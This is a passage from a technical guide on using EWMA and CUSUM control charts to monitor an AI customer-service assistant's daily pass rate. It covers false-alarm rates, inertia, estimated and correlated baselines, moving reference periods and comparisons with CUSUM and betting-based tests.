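Hunter, who promoted the EWMA chart in the 1980s, suggested choosing the λ that best forecasts the next result in past data. Lucas and Saccucci disagree because they think a chart should guard against shifts that may happen in the future. If the assistant's daily results vary independently around a constant 90%, the best forecast is always 90%, so the best forecasting weight is close to zero. A chart with that weight would barely respond to a decline.

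### What an ARL0 of 500 means

An ARL0 of 500 doesn't mean that a false alarm arrives around day 500. Lucas and Saccucci found that, apart from very short runs, the run lengths of an in-control EWMA chart nearly follow a geometric distribution, as those of a Shewhart chart do. On each day the chart has about a 1 in 500 chance of a false alarm, however long it has already run. The probability of at least one false alarm within n points is

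1 − (1 − 1/500)^n

The chance of a false alarm is 6% within the first 30 points and 18% within the first 100. It reaches 50% at about 346 points, the median run length, which is well below the average because a few runs are very long. About one chart in seven runs for more than 1,000 points without a false alarm.

SAS cites Crowder's caution that a satisfactory ARL0 doesn't guarantee an acceptable chance of an early false signal. An alarm in the first month is therefore weak evidence that the chart was set up wrongly. The exact limits described earlier add slightly to the early risk. With L = 2.962, the chance of a false alarm on day 1 is 0.3%, compared with a long-run average of 0.2% a day. With constant limits, the day-1 chance is practically zero, since the first result would have to be almost five standard deviations from the baseline.

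ARL0 is also measured in points, not time. An ARL0 of 500 points is about 16 months for a chart with one point a day and three weeks for an hourly chart.

### Many charts at once

Suppose the company sells 50 products and keeps a separate chart for each, with 400 graded conversations a day per product. If every chart has an ARL0 of 500, the company gets an average of 50/500 = 0.1 false alarms a day, or one every 10 days. If the charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is 95%. Correlated charts would produce the same average number of false alarms, but the alarms would come in clusters.

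Whether this is too many depends on how often performance really declines. Let T be the average number of days until a real decline begins on a chart, and suppose that every decline lasts until the chart detects it. False alarms then arrive at a rate of 1/ARL0 per in-control day, and real declines at a rate of 1/T. The share of alarms that are true is

(1/T) / (1/T + 1/ARL0) = ARL0 / (ARL0 + T)

If each product has a real decline about once every 2,500 days, the share of alarms that are true is 500/3,000, or 17%. If we ignore the short periods of decline, the 50 charts produce about 7 true alarms and 37 false ones a year. With one decline every 250 days per product, two-thirds of the alarms would be true.

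The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to widen the limits. According to Lucas and Saccucci, the best design for detecting a 1σ shift takes 10.2 points with an ARL0 of 500, 11.7 with an ARL0 of 1,000 and 15.2 with an ARL0 of 5,000. Cutting false alarms tenfold thus lengthens the delay by about half. At an ARL0 of 5,000, the 50 charts would give fewer than 4 false alarms a year, and two-thirds of all alarms would be true. The extra five days of delay would add about 30 failures to the graded sample for each 1σ decline. That comes to about 220 a year, or 7 for each false alarm avoided. A company that grades every conversation can compare this figure directly with the cost of an investigation, but if it grades only a tenth of them, the real number of failures is ten times higher.

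The team can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false signals among all signals. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the team calculates a p-value for each chart. This is the probability of an EWMA at least as low as the one observed if nothing has changed. The team ranks the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than kq/50, where q is the highest false discovery rate it will accept. It then investigates the k charts with the smallest p-values.

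With q = 1%, a chart that falls alone needs a p-value of 0.0002 to signal, which means its EWMA must be about 3.5 of its own standard deviations below the centre. If ten charts fall together, each needs to be only 2.9 standard deviations below. This makes the procedure useful for faults that affect many products at once, such as a change to the underlying model. However, it controls errors separately for each day. If the charts are independent, q is the chance of at least one false signal on a day when nothing is wrong. Setting q to 10% would therefore produce false signals on one such day in ten.

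The company can also chart the pooled pass rate of all 50 products. This rate is based on 20,000 conversations a day and has a standard deviation of 0.21 points if the conversations are independent. A general decline of 0.5 points is a shift of 2.4σ on the pooled chart, which detects it in about 3 days with λ = 0.2. On any one product's chart, the same decline is a shift of only 0.33σ and takes an average of between 42 and 150 days to detect. The pooled chart is poor at detecting a fault in a single product, because a fall of 5 points in one product lowers the overall rate by 0.1 points, less than half a standard deviation. The product's own chart would detect that fall in about 2 days. A sensible arrangement is one pooled chart with ordinary limits, plus individual charts with wider limits.

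### Inertia

A good spell just before a decline delays detection of the decline, an effect statisticians call inertia. *The Inertial Properties of Quality Control Charts* (Woodall and Mahmoud, 2005) proposed a measure of inertia called signal resistance, the largest deviation from target that fails to produce an immediate signal.

The measure for the lower limit of an EWMA chart follows from the updating rule. With distances in standard deviations of a daily result, when the EWMA is w above the baseline, the next result triggers a signal only if it is more than (h + (1−λ)w)/λ below the baseline. The worst case is w = h, when the EWMA is at the upper limit, and the expression simplifies to L√((2−λ)/λ). The table gives the lowest daily pass rate that could occur without triggering a signal on the assistant's chart, for designs with an ARL0 of 500.

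| Weight | EWMA at the centre line | EWMA at the upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Shewhart) | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.2 | 82.6% | 76.7% |
| 0.1 | 80.3% | 71.6% |
| 0.05 | 77.4% | 65.5% |

With λ = 0.05, more than a third of the day's conversations could fail without an immediate signal. If the failures continued, the chart would signal soon afterwards, but it could miss a severe fault that lasted only one day.

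Inertia also delays the detection of lasting declines. Suppose the true pass rate drops to 88%. With λ = 0.05, the expected EWMA crosses the lower limit on day 8 if it starts from the centre line and on day 13 if it starts from the upper limit. The proportional increase in delay is greater for larger shifts. In Lucas and Saccucci's worst-case figures, the average delay rises by about a third for the 1σ shift mentioned earlier and by about 60% for a 3σ shift (from 2.62 points to 4.21).

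The worst case is rare while a process is in control, because the EWMA seldom gets near its limits by chance. But a temporary improvement, such as a few weeks of unusually easy questions for the assistant, can push it there. Ghasemian and Noorossana (2024) studied EWMA charts that had missed temporary shifts and concluded that inertia is sometimes a serious problem. They propose choosing the pair with the smallest ARL1 among those that keep the probability of signal resistance acceptably low.

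A larger weight suits a team concerned about the worst-case delay. *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (2018) analyses charts that smooth several measures together. For these charts, the weight that minimised the worst-case delay was substantially larger than the weights that minimised the zero-state and steady-state delays. A team that keeps a small weight can limit the signal resistance to the values in the middle column of the table by capping the EWMA at the baseline mean, as described earlier.

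### Adding a Shewhart limit

Woodall and Mahmoud support using Shewhart limits alongside an EWMA chart, especially when the weight is small. The combined chart signals if the EWMA crosses its limit or if a single day's result crosses the separate, wider Shewhart limit. The EWMA detects small, lasting declines, and the Shewhart limit detects a collapse on the day it happens, whatever the EWMA's value.

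The extra limits must be wider than the usual three standard deviations, or they will produce too many false alarms. Adding limits at 3σ to a chart with an ARL0 of 500 would reduce its ARL0 to a little over 200. For such a chart, Lucas and Saccucci recommend limits between 4.0σ and 4.5σ. At 4σ, a normally distributed result crosses either limit about once in 16,000 points, so ARL0 falls only to about 485. For the assistant, the lower 4σ limit is a pass rate of 84%, or 336 passes out of 400. With λ = 0.2, an EWMA on the centre line would already signal at a result of 82.6%, so the extra limit is only slightly stricter. It helps much more with λ = 0.05, where the EWMA would not signal until a result fell to 77.4%.

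A combined chart is a poor choice when isolated outliers are common, for example because the grading script sometimes reads incomplete transcripts. For these cases, Lucas and Saccucci tested a rule that excludes a single result beyond 4σ from the EWMA but signals if two occur in a row. They advise against using it routinely, because outliers are themselves a sign of a problem that needs fixing.

### A head start after a repair

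A chart needs to be most sensitive just after it starts or restarts, because the new version may be faulty or the repair may have failed. Starting the EWMA at the baseline mean assumes that performance is normal. The fast initial response feature starts it part of the way towards the limit, so it reaches the limit sooner if there is a fault and returns to the centre if performance is normal.

Lucas and Saccucci run two EWMAs at once, one starting halfway to the upper limit and the other halfway to the lower, and drop one when they nearly converge. In their example with λ = 0.25, a process that was already off target produced a signal at the third observation instead of the sixth. A team that watches only for declines needs only the lower EWMA. The assistant's EWMA would restart at 0.8926 instead of 0.90. If the true rate were still 0.88 after a failed repair, the expected EWMA would cross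 the constant limit on day 4 instead of day 7.

The head start helps most when the weight is small, as their run lengths for two-sided charts show.

| Weight | ARL0 without head start | ARL0 with head start | Delay for 1σ without head start | Delay for 1σ with head start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 500 | 475 | 10.5 | 7.93 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 468 | 10.3 | 6.87 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 434 | 11.4 | 6.93 |

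Starting three-quarters of the way to the limit would cut the delay at λ = 0.05 to 4.28 points, but it would reduce ARL0 to 312. The extra false alarms come soon after the restart, when the team is probably watching closely anyway.

Exact limits have a similar but milder effect. For λ = 0.1 and L = 2.7, SigmaXL's figures show that switching from constant to exact limits lowers the delay from 9.73 points to 7.54 for a 1σ shift present from the first point, and lowers ARL0 from 369 to 356. The head-start figures assume constant limits, so a team combining the two should simulate the chart to find its ARL0.

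## When the false-alarm rate is not the one designed for

The assistant's chart has a designed ARL0 of 500 days, assuming that the baseline mean and spread are exactly right, each day's result is independent of the last, and the spread stays constant. Real monitoring data rarely meet all of these conditions, and most departures produce extra false alarms. ARL0 is also sensitive to the width of the limits. In SAS's table of run lengths for λ = 0.25, it falls from 503 at L = 3 to 124 at L = 2.5 and 39 at L = 2. Underestimating the standard deviation by a sixth has the same effect as lowering L from 3 to 2.5, so it quadruples the false alarms.

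### A baseline estimated from limited data

Suppose the company calculates the baseline mean from 30 days of results. That mean has a standard error of σ/√30 = 0.18σ, or 0.27 percentage points for the assistant. At λ = 0.2 the EWMA's standard deviation is σ/3, so the centre line is typically off by more than half an EWMA standard deviation. An error of 0.18σ makes an assistant that is working normally look as if it has already shifted by that amount, and the chart's ARL0 drops from 500 to about 230.

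The same error would lower the ARL0 of a Shewhart chart only to about 425. *A head-to-head comparative study of the conditional performance of control charts* (Zwetsloot and Woodall, 2017) found across many simulated baselines that errors in the mean hardly affect a Shewhart chart but do affect an EWMA chart. The EWMA chart is designed to detect small shifts, and an error in the baseline looks like one. The problem grows as the weight λ shrinks. At λ = 0.05 the EWMA's standard deviation is 0.16σ, less than the typical error of a 30-day baseline.

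If the 30 days happened to be good, the baseline is too high and the chart gives false alarms about a decline. If they happened to be bad, the baseline is too low and real declines take longer to detect. With a baseline 0.18σ too low, a fall to 88.5% takes about 15 days to detect on average instead of 10.5, and a fall to 89.25% takes about 100 days instead of 42. *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* (Jones, Champ and Rigdon, 2001) reported that estimated baselines can cause substantially more false alarms and also make the chart less sensitive.

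The estimated spread also has an error, and a standard deviation calculated from 30 daily results has a standard error of about 13%. An estimate 13% too low gives the assistant's chart an ARL0 of about 170, and one 13% too high gives about 1,700. The average of the two is 935, well above the design value, yet the chart with the low estimate produces three times as many false alarms as intended. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that early false alarms can become more likely even where the average run length increases. For EWMA charts of variances with only an upper limit, *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* calls it misleading to aim for a certain average ARL0.

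*Another Look at the EWMA Control Chart with Estimated Parameters* (Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues) therefore treats the average run length as a random variable that depends on which baseline data a team happened to collect. A team can then require, for example, that ARL0 be at least 500 for 90% of possible baselines. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) strongly recommends this approach.

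Standard limits fall far short of such a guarantee. In *Guaranteed in-control performance of the EWMA chart for monitoring the mean*, Diko, Chakraborti and Does (2019) simulated many baselines, each made up of samples of five measurements, and calculated the ARL0 of the chart based on each one. With λ = 0.1 and a designed ARL0 of 500, one chart in twenty had an ARL0 of 50 or less with 30 baseline samples, 141 or less with 100, and 381 or less with 1,000.

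The recommended baseline length depends on what the team wants. Jones and colleagues looked at average performance, Saleh and colleagues at how much ARL0 varies from one baseline to another, and Diko and colleagues at the chance of a low ARL0. The table shows how many baseline samples each approach requires for a designed ARL0 of 200, using figures compiled by Diko and colleagues.

| Requirement | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
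| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable average performance | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Little variation between baselines | 600 | 700 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 90% chance that ARL0 exceeds 160 | 900 | 600 | 400 | 370 |
| 90% chance that ARL0 exceeds 180 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 90% chance that ARL0 exceeds 200 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |

The approaches lead to opposite conclusions about whether a small weight needs more data or less. This is probably because the measure of variation between baselines also counts charts whose ARL0 is far above the target, which are more common with a large weight. When false alarms are the main concern, the other rows are a better guide, and in those rows small weights need longer baselines.

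At one sample a day, 600 samples take about 20 months and 3,000 take more than eight years. Few AI systems stay unchanged for that long, so most teams have to widen the limits instead. For λ = 0.2 and a 90% chance that ARL0 exceeds 500, Diko and colleagues calculate an L of 3.70 with 30 baseline samples, 3.49 with 50, 3.28 with 100 and 3.10 with 300, compared with 2.962 for a known baseline. They found these values by simulating baselines and raising L until only 10% of the charts had an ARL0 of 500 or less.

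Wider limits slow detection, especially of small shifts. In one set of results for λ = 0.2, an ARL0 of 200 and 50 baseline samples, they raise the median delay from 10 points to 14 for a 1σ shift and from 29 to 55 for a 0.5σ shift. With 100 baseline samples, the delays with wider limits are 12 and 42 points. A team can recover some of the speed by accepting a higher risk that its chart falls short of the intended ARL0. In one example with λ = 0.1, 85% of charts with ordinary limits fell short, so limits that let 20% fall short instead of 10% were still far better.

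Grading more conversations each day may be a faster way to improve the baseline. Grading 1,600 conversations a day for 30 days gives as precise a mean as grading 400 a day for 120 days, if the assistant's true pass rate is the same every day.

### Correlated results

Bad days often come together. If a delivery company has a week of delays, the assistant gets a week of difficult questions. A daily evaluation that reuses the same test questions will also repeat much of the same chance error each day. Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026), in *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, note that on correlated data EWMA charts often produce too many false alarms or miss real shifts that the correlation hides.

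The simplest model of such data is first-order autocorrelation. Results one day apart have correlation φ, results two days apart have correlation φ², and results k days apart have correlation φ^k. The variance of the EWMA then includes a term for each pair of days as well as each day's own variance. Write q for 1−λ. In the long run

Var(z_t) = σ²λ²(1 + q² + q⁴ + …)(1 + 2φq + 2φ²q² + …)

The first bracket gives the usual variance, σ²λ/(2−λ), when multiplied by σ²λ². The second is a geometric series that sums to

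(1 + φ(1−λ)) / (1 − φ(1−λ))

With φ = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, this factor is 1.24/0.76 = 1.63, so the EWMA's standard deviation is 28% larger than the formula for independent data gives. Limits set at L = 2.962 therefore have an effective L of 2.32, which would give an ARL0 of about 90 for independent data. The correlated chart's ARL0 is somewhat higher, because its EWMA moves more slowly and its excursions beyond the limits come in longer clusters, but it is still far below 500. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective L to 2.73, and one of 0.5 reduces it to 1.94.

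Correlation also makes the baseline less informative. At φ = 0.3, a long run of correlated days gives as much information as a run of independent days 54% as long (0.7/1.3), so a 30-day baseline is equivalent to about 16 independent days. The team may not notice the correlation, since an estimate of it from 30 days has a standard error of about 0.18. With 100 days the standard error is 0.1, and a correlation of 0.3 is easy to detect.

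Louw and colleagues describe a common repair, which is to fit a time-series model and chart its forecast errors. For first-order autocorrelation the forecast error is

e_t = x_t − [μ_0 + φ(x_(t−1) − μ_0)]

If the model is right, these errors are independent and the ordinary run-length tables apply. However, the chart detects a lasting decline more slowly because the forecast adapts to it. When the pass rate falls and stays down, the first forecast error contains the whole fall, but later ones contain only a fraction 1−φ of it. At φ = 0.3, a fall of 1σ shifts the later errors by 0.73 standard deviations, which takes about 19 days to detect, compared with 10.5 for independent data.

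The team can also keep the ordinary EWMA and widen its limits. Multiplying L by 1.28 gives 3.78, which puts the assistant's limits at about 88.1% and 91.9%. ARL0 is then somewhat above 500 because of the clustering. This chart is easier to read than a chart of forecast errors because it stays in percentage points, but it too detects drift more slowly than a chart of independent results.

With a block bootstrap, the team doesn't have to choose a model for the correlation. It cuts the baseline into blocks of, say, ten consecutive days, draws blocks at random with replacement, and joins them into long artificial series in which nothing has changed. It then runs the chart on these series and adjusts L until the average run length is 500. The blocks preserve the correlation between neighbouring days, but a 30-day baseline has too few separate blocks for this to work well. The bootstrap also treats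 the baseline mean as exact unless the team re-estimates it from an artificial baseline each time. Apart from one study that bootstraps a first-order model, Does and colleagues found little research that combines correlated data with a guaranteed ARL0.

Louw and colleagues also examine a chart with a moving centre line, which uses yesterday's EWMA as the forecast and signals when today's raw result is too far from it. This can work for data whose level wanders, and they simulate moderate and large shifts, but the chart is poor at detecting a slow decline. If the pass rate falls by b points a day, the average forecast error settles at b/λ points. For the assistant, a fall of 0.1 points a day produces an average error of half a point, while three-sigma limits would be at least 4.5 points from the forecast.

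### Extra variation, uneven samples and weekly cycles

The assistant's σ of 0.015, from the pass-fail formula, covers only the luck of which conversations the graders sample. If the mix of questions also makes the true pass rate vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.010, the total is

√(0.015² + 0.010²) = 0.018

Limits calculated from 0.015 then have an effective L of 2.46, and ARL0 falls to about 130. Grading more conversations makes this error worse, because it reduces only the sampling noise. With 1,600 conversations a day, the effective L is 1.78 and the chart gives a false alarm roughly once a month.

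The team can fix this by calculating the standard deviation from the daily pass rates themselves. If their variance is clearly larger than the pass-fail formula predicts, the formula is leaving out a source of variation. One very bad day in the baseline can inflate the estimated standard deviation, so Does and colleagues point to robust estimators that limit the influence of outliers. The team can also remove a known cause of the variation. If questions about customs duties are harder than questions about refunds, the team can calculate the pass rate expected from each day's mix and chart the difference between the actual and expected rates. The limits can then stay narrower, but the chart will no longer show when a harder mix is lowering the overall pass rate.

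The spread also changes when the number of graded conversations changes. SAS's documentation gives limits that account for the size of every past sample. For a pass rate p and n_t graded conversations on day t, the same calculation is easier as a running update of the EWMA's variance:

v_t = λ² p(1−p)/n_t + (1−λ)² v_(t−1)

The limits on day t are Lσ_z above and below the baseline, where σ_z = √v_t. If the true rate also varies, its variance is added to p(1−p)/n_t.

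Suppose the graders check 400 conversations on each weekday but only 100 on each weekend day. The EWMA's standard deviation then ranges from 0.55 points on Friday to 0.84 on Sunday, so the lower limit ranges from 88.4% to 87.5%. A constant limit of 88.5% would cause many false alarms at weekends. The company could plot a point after every 400 graded conversations instead of every day, but it would wait longer for a point at weekends.

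A weekly cycle in the pass rate itself needs a different fix. If the assistant's pass rate is 90.6% on weekdays and 88.5% at weekends, the weekly average is 90%, but the expected EWMA falls from 90.3% on Friday to 89.6% on Sunday. Even with 400 conversations every day, Sunday's lower limit is only 2.2 EWMA standard deviations below the expected EWMA, instead of 2.96, so false alarms are most likely on Sundays. Estimating the spread from all the daily rates together doesn't solve this, because it counts the predictable swing as random variation and widens the limits on every day of the week.

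The team can subtract the baseline average for each kind of day and chart what remains, or plot one point a week. Longer cycles are harder to remove. The team needs at least a year of data to estimate a yearly cycle and several years to tell it apart from a one-off change, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model.

### Fixed or re-estimated baselines

Adding new results to the baseline during monitoring would reduce its error. Self-starting charts, described by Does and colleagues, begin with a small baseline and update their estimates as results arrive. But the team may update the baseline after an undetected decline has begun. *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (2019) also identifies the opposite mistake, in which the team wrongly excludes normal results as suspect.

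*Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (Huberts, Goedhart and Does, 2022) tests a rule, proposed by Capizzi and Masarotto, that delays each baseline update until the new results look normal. Let d be the number of results since the last update. The rule standardises these results with the current baseline, adds up the squares of the standardised values, and updates the baseline only when the sum is below 1.5d − 50. If nothing has changed and the current estimates are accurate, each square averages 1, so the sum falls below the threshold after about 100 results. After a shift of 0.5σ, each square averages 1.25, and the wait doubles to about 200 results.

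A Shewhart chart with an ARL0 of 500 also takes about 200 points to detect that shift, so the shifted results often enter the baseline first. In simulations with an ARL0 of 370 and a baseline of 50 observations, this happened on more than 60% of Shewhart charts. An EWMA chart with λ = 0.2 and a known baseline detects the same shift in about 42 points, so it is more likely to signal before shifted results enter the baseline. Huberts and colleagues also found that updating with contaminated results can still improve average performance, presumably because limits based on 50 observations are so imprecise that the extra data help. For large shifts, EWMA charts did better with a longer delay.

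A fixed baseline becomes less relevant over time when a system is supposed to change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied this problem in simulated groups of language-model agents, using Shewhart-type charts rather than EWMA charts. Five agents answered 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of them changed over time. The agents questioned one another and stored what they learned. Agents that could replace old answers did much better on the changing questions than agents that couldn't, whose accuracy on those questions fell to about 20%.

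At each step, the researchers summarised the group's behaviour in a single number. When they calculated fixed limits from steps 100 to 300, later points repeatedly fell below the lower limit and set off alarms, although the agents were only learning. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps moved with the group's behaviour and avoided most of these false alarms.

The moving limits also adapted to changes that should have triggered an alarm. Helm and colleagues prove that if results are otherwise independent and a lasting shift occurs, the chance of a signal returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate once the window contains only results from after the shift. This holds for a shift of any size, because the chart then compares the new level with itself. The limits can adapt to deliberate change in the same way if it is slow enough.

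They point out that the cause is the moving reference, so a chart that accumulates evidence, such as CUSUM, has the same weakness. An EWMA chart would have it too, although it would usually detect a sudden 1σ shift long before a 200-day window had absorbed it. Slow declines are the greater risk. Suppose the assistant loses 0.01 points a day, or 3.65 points a year, and the centre line is the average of the previous 30 days. Those results are 15.5 days old on average, so today's expected pass rate is only 0.155 points below the centre line, about a tenth of a daily standard deviation. The gap stays that small no matter how far performance falls. With a fixed baseline the gap keeps growing, and the expected EWMA crosses the lower limit after about five months, when the pass rate has fallen by 1.5 points.

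The experiment is weaker evidence against fixed baselines for performance measures than it may seem. Helm and colleagues charted a number that describes how the group behaves, not how well it performs, so learning and deterioration can both move it outside the limits. A higher pass rate is better, so an assistant that learns should not cross the lower limit. A fixed baseline is still a problem if the task becomes harder for reasons that the company accepts, such as expansion into a new market. The simulation was also simpler than a deployed system, and the researchers calculated their summary number from the whole series, including later steps, which a live monitor could not do.

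One compromise is to chart the same results against two references, one frozen at launch and the other moving. The moving reference is good for finding sudden changes, even after the pass rate has settled at a new level, but it misses slow ones. The frozen reference shows the total decline since launch, but its chart keeps signalling after a change the company has accepted. If the team ignores those signals, it can miss a slow decline that begins later, because the moving chart won't detect it either. The frozen chart therefore needs a new baseline after an accepted change. Running a second chart also adds false alarms.

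Ending the reference period a while before the present gives the chart more time to detect a change. If the centre line is the average of days 31 to 90 before today, a sudden fall can't affect it for a month. The assistant's decline of 0.01 points a day would eventually put results 0.6 points below the centre line instead of 0.155, which is much easier to detect. An even slower decline would still go undetected, and after a planned change the chart would compare new results with outdated ones for up to three months.

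The company can also set a fixed floor, such as a pass rate of 88%, and investigate whenever the average falls below it. This limits how far the pass rate can fall unnoticed as a moving reference follows it down. The floor doesn't catch declines that stay above it, so the assistant could slip from 90% to 88.5% and stay there.

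## How EWMA compares with CUSUM and newer sequential tests

The main alternative to the EWMA chart is E. S. Page's cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. An EWMA gives older results gradually less weight, while a CUSUM weights all results since its last reset equally and resets to zero when the accumulated evidence of a decline disappears.

### The CUSUM chart

To watch for a decline, the chart keeps a running sum C_t that starts at 0:

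C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + (μ_0 − x_t) − K)

K is the allowance, a daily shortfall small enough to ignore. The chart signals when C_t exceeds a threshold H. A second sum, with the sign of the shortfall reversed, is used to detect improvements.

For the assistant with 400 graded conversations a day, counting failures is easier. The baseline is 40 failures a day and σ is 6. A common allowance is 0.5σ, or 3 failures. Each day the chart therefore adds the number of failures minus 43 to a running total, and replaces a negative total with 0. Lucas and Saccucci give an ARL0 of 465 for a two-sided CUSUM with this allowance and a threshold of 5σ. Raising the threshold to 5.07σ, or 30.4 failures, brings ARL0 to about 500, the same as for the assistant's EWMA chart.

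If the pass rate drops to 88%, there will be an average of 48 failures a day. With exactly 48 every day, the CUSUM would rise by 5 a day, reaching 30 after six days and 35 after seven, so it would cross the threshold on day 7, as the expected EWMA does. For the steady decline of 0.1 points a day, the same calculation gives day 20, compared with day 19 for the EWMA.

The two charts also agree on the 16 days of simulated results used earlier, in which the true rate falls after day 10. Both signal on day 16. The CUSUM never exceeds 6 in the first ten days and is at 0 on day 10, then goes to 4, 4, 17, 18, 22 and 31. Its last day at zero gives an estimate of when the decline began, which is exactly right here. However, an EWMA of 0.888 is an estimate of the assistant's current rate, which can't be read from a CUSUM of 22.

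### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

Forty-three failures is halfway between the 40 expected at a pass rate of 90% and the 46 expected at 88.5%, so a day with 43 is about equally probable at either rate, and a day with more is evidence for the lower one. If the results are normally distributed, the amount the chart adds each day is proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the day's result is at 88.5% than at 90%. A CUSUM is therefore a running test for a shift of one particular size, and the right allowance is half that shift.

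Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's method, the CUSUM, is exactly optimal. An earlier result had shown only that it is asymptotically optimal. The proof measures each method by its worst case, which is the longest average delay over all possible dates of change and all possible runs of earlier results. The CUSUM has the shortest such delay among all methods with at least a given ARL0. As *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* notes, the proof assumes independent results that follow one distribution before the change and another after it. The CUSUM must also use the right likelihood ratio, so the team has to know both distributions.

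Other criteria can favour other methods. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, observes that existing criteria differ significantly in how they treat the time of the change. A version of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which sums likelihood ratios instead of their logarithms, is asymptotically optimal if the aim is a short average delay instead of a short worst-case delay. Yakir's *A note on optimal detection of a change in distribution* credits this result to Pollak.

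The CUSUM's optimality matters less when the size of the decline is unknown. With an ARL0 of 465, a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5σ takes 38 days on average to detect a shift of 0.5σ. An allowance of 0.25σ cuts this to about 30 days but lengthens the delay for a 1σ shift from 10.4 days to about 12. Choosing the allowance, like choosing λ for an EWMA chart, involves a compromise between detecting small shifts quickly and detecting large ones quickly.

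### Run lengths side by side

Lucas and Saccucci compared the CUSUM with a threshold of 5σ to an EWMA chart with λ = 0.133 and L = 2.856. Both charts have an ARL0 of 465 and are designed to detect a shift of 1σ. The table shows average delays for a shift that is present when monitoring starts (zero state) and for one that begins later (steady state).

| Shift in σ | EWMA, zero state | CUSUM, zero state | EWMA, steady state | CUSUM, steady state | EWMA, worst case |
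| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 116 | 139 | 114 | 137 | 97.6 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.0 | 32.6 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 9.84 | 9.62 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 4.04 | 4.01 | 3.98 | 3.68 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 2.57 | 2.61 | 2.38 | 4.21 |

The EWMA chart detects shifts smaller than 1σ sooner, and the CUSUM chart detects larger ones slightly sooner. Near the shift that both charts are designed to detect, their delays differ by less than a day. A head start halfway to the limit helps the CUSUM a little more than the EWMA, reducing its delay for a 1σ shift to 6.35 days, compared with 6.99 for the EWMA.

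The CUSUM's optimality shows in its worst-case delay. Knoth and colleagues point out that this delay equals its zero-state delay, because the sum can't fall below zero and so a period of good performance can't offset a later decline. For a 1σ shift, the worst-case delay is 10.4 days for the CUSUM and 13.3 for the EWMA. A team worried about inertia has a good reason to choose a CUSUM, although the EWMA is seldom at its worst position when a shift begins.

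Lucas and Saccucci conclude that EWMA and CUSUM charts have run lengths that differ little in practice, and that the choice between them can rest on non-statistical considerations. They recommend that an organisation already using one for most purposes use it throughout. A team that uses neither could reasonably start with the EWMA because it is easy to read.

### Newer moving-average charts

Statisticians have published dozens of charts that extend or combine EWMA and CUSUM. Some smooth an EWMA again, once or twice. Others feed an EWMA into a CUSUM, or average all the results since monitoring began. Papers that propose these charts usually report shorter detection delays than with the ordinary ones.

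Knoth and colleagues' comparison of repeated smoothing shows how much this advantage depends on testing only changes that are present from the start. They matched a double EWMA chart with λ = 0.1 to an ordinary EWMA chart with λ = 0.05, so that both plotted values had about the same long-run variance, and set ARL0 to 200. For a shift of 0.67σ present from the start, both charts took 10.7 points on average. For changes that began after monitoring had been running for some time, the ordinary chart was faster at every size of shift they considered:

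| Shift in σ | EWMA, λ = 0.05 | Double EWMA, λ = 0.1 | Triple EWMA, λ = 0.13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| 1.12 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| 2.24 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| 4.47 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

Repeated smoothing gives the newest result very little weight. This hardly matters on the first day, because there are no older results to outweigh the new one and the exact limits are still narrow. Later, bad results don't count fully until they have aged, which delays detection.

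When Knoth and colleagues compared the mixed EWMA–CUSUM chart with a CUSUM that had an allowance below 0.5σ, the mixed chart had only a slight advantage, for small shifts within the first few points. It had seemed better at detecting small shifts in an earlier comparison, where the CUSUM had an allowance of 0.5σ, which suits a 1σ shift. Knoth and colleagues also tested the plain moving average, which gives the last w results equal weight. Among charts tuned for the same shift, it came second to the EWMA at every shift size.

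Some faults are present from the first day, for example after a bad release, and this is the best argument for the newer charts. But exact limits or a head start also make an ordinary EWMA chart more sensitive early on, without slowing detection later.

Louw and colleagues report that their new windowed chart outperforms EWMA and CUSUM charts on correlated data. After each alarm, the chart suppresses further signals for a set number of points, which reduces false alarms after a large shift. This rule doesn't make the first alarm earlier, and a team could add it to an ordinary chart.

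### Tests by betting

A different approach measures evidence of change by the wealth of an imaginary bettor. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. The bettor's wealth can't grow on average while the system stays the same, so a large increase is evidence of a change.

For the assistant, suppose each failed conversation multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and each pass multiplies it by 0.9833. At a pass rate of 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.15 + 0.9 × 0.9833 = 1, so the bet is fair. A day with 43 failures leaves the wealth almost unchanged. A day with 46 failures, the average at a pass rate of 88.5%, multiplies it by about 1.6, and an ordinary day with 40 failures multiplies it by about 0.63. These multipliers are likelihood ratios for 88.5% against 90%, so the logarithm of the wealth behaves much like a CUSUM without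 the reset to zero.

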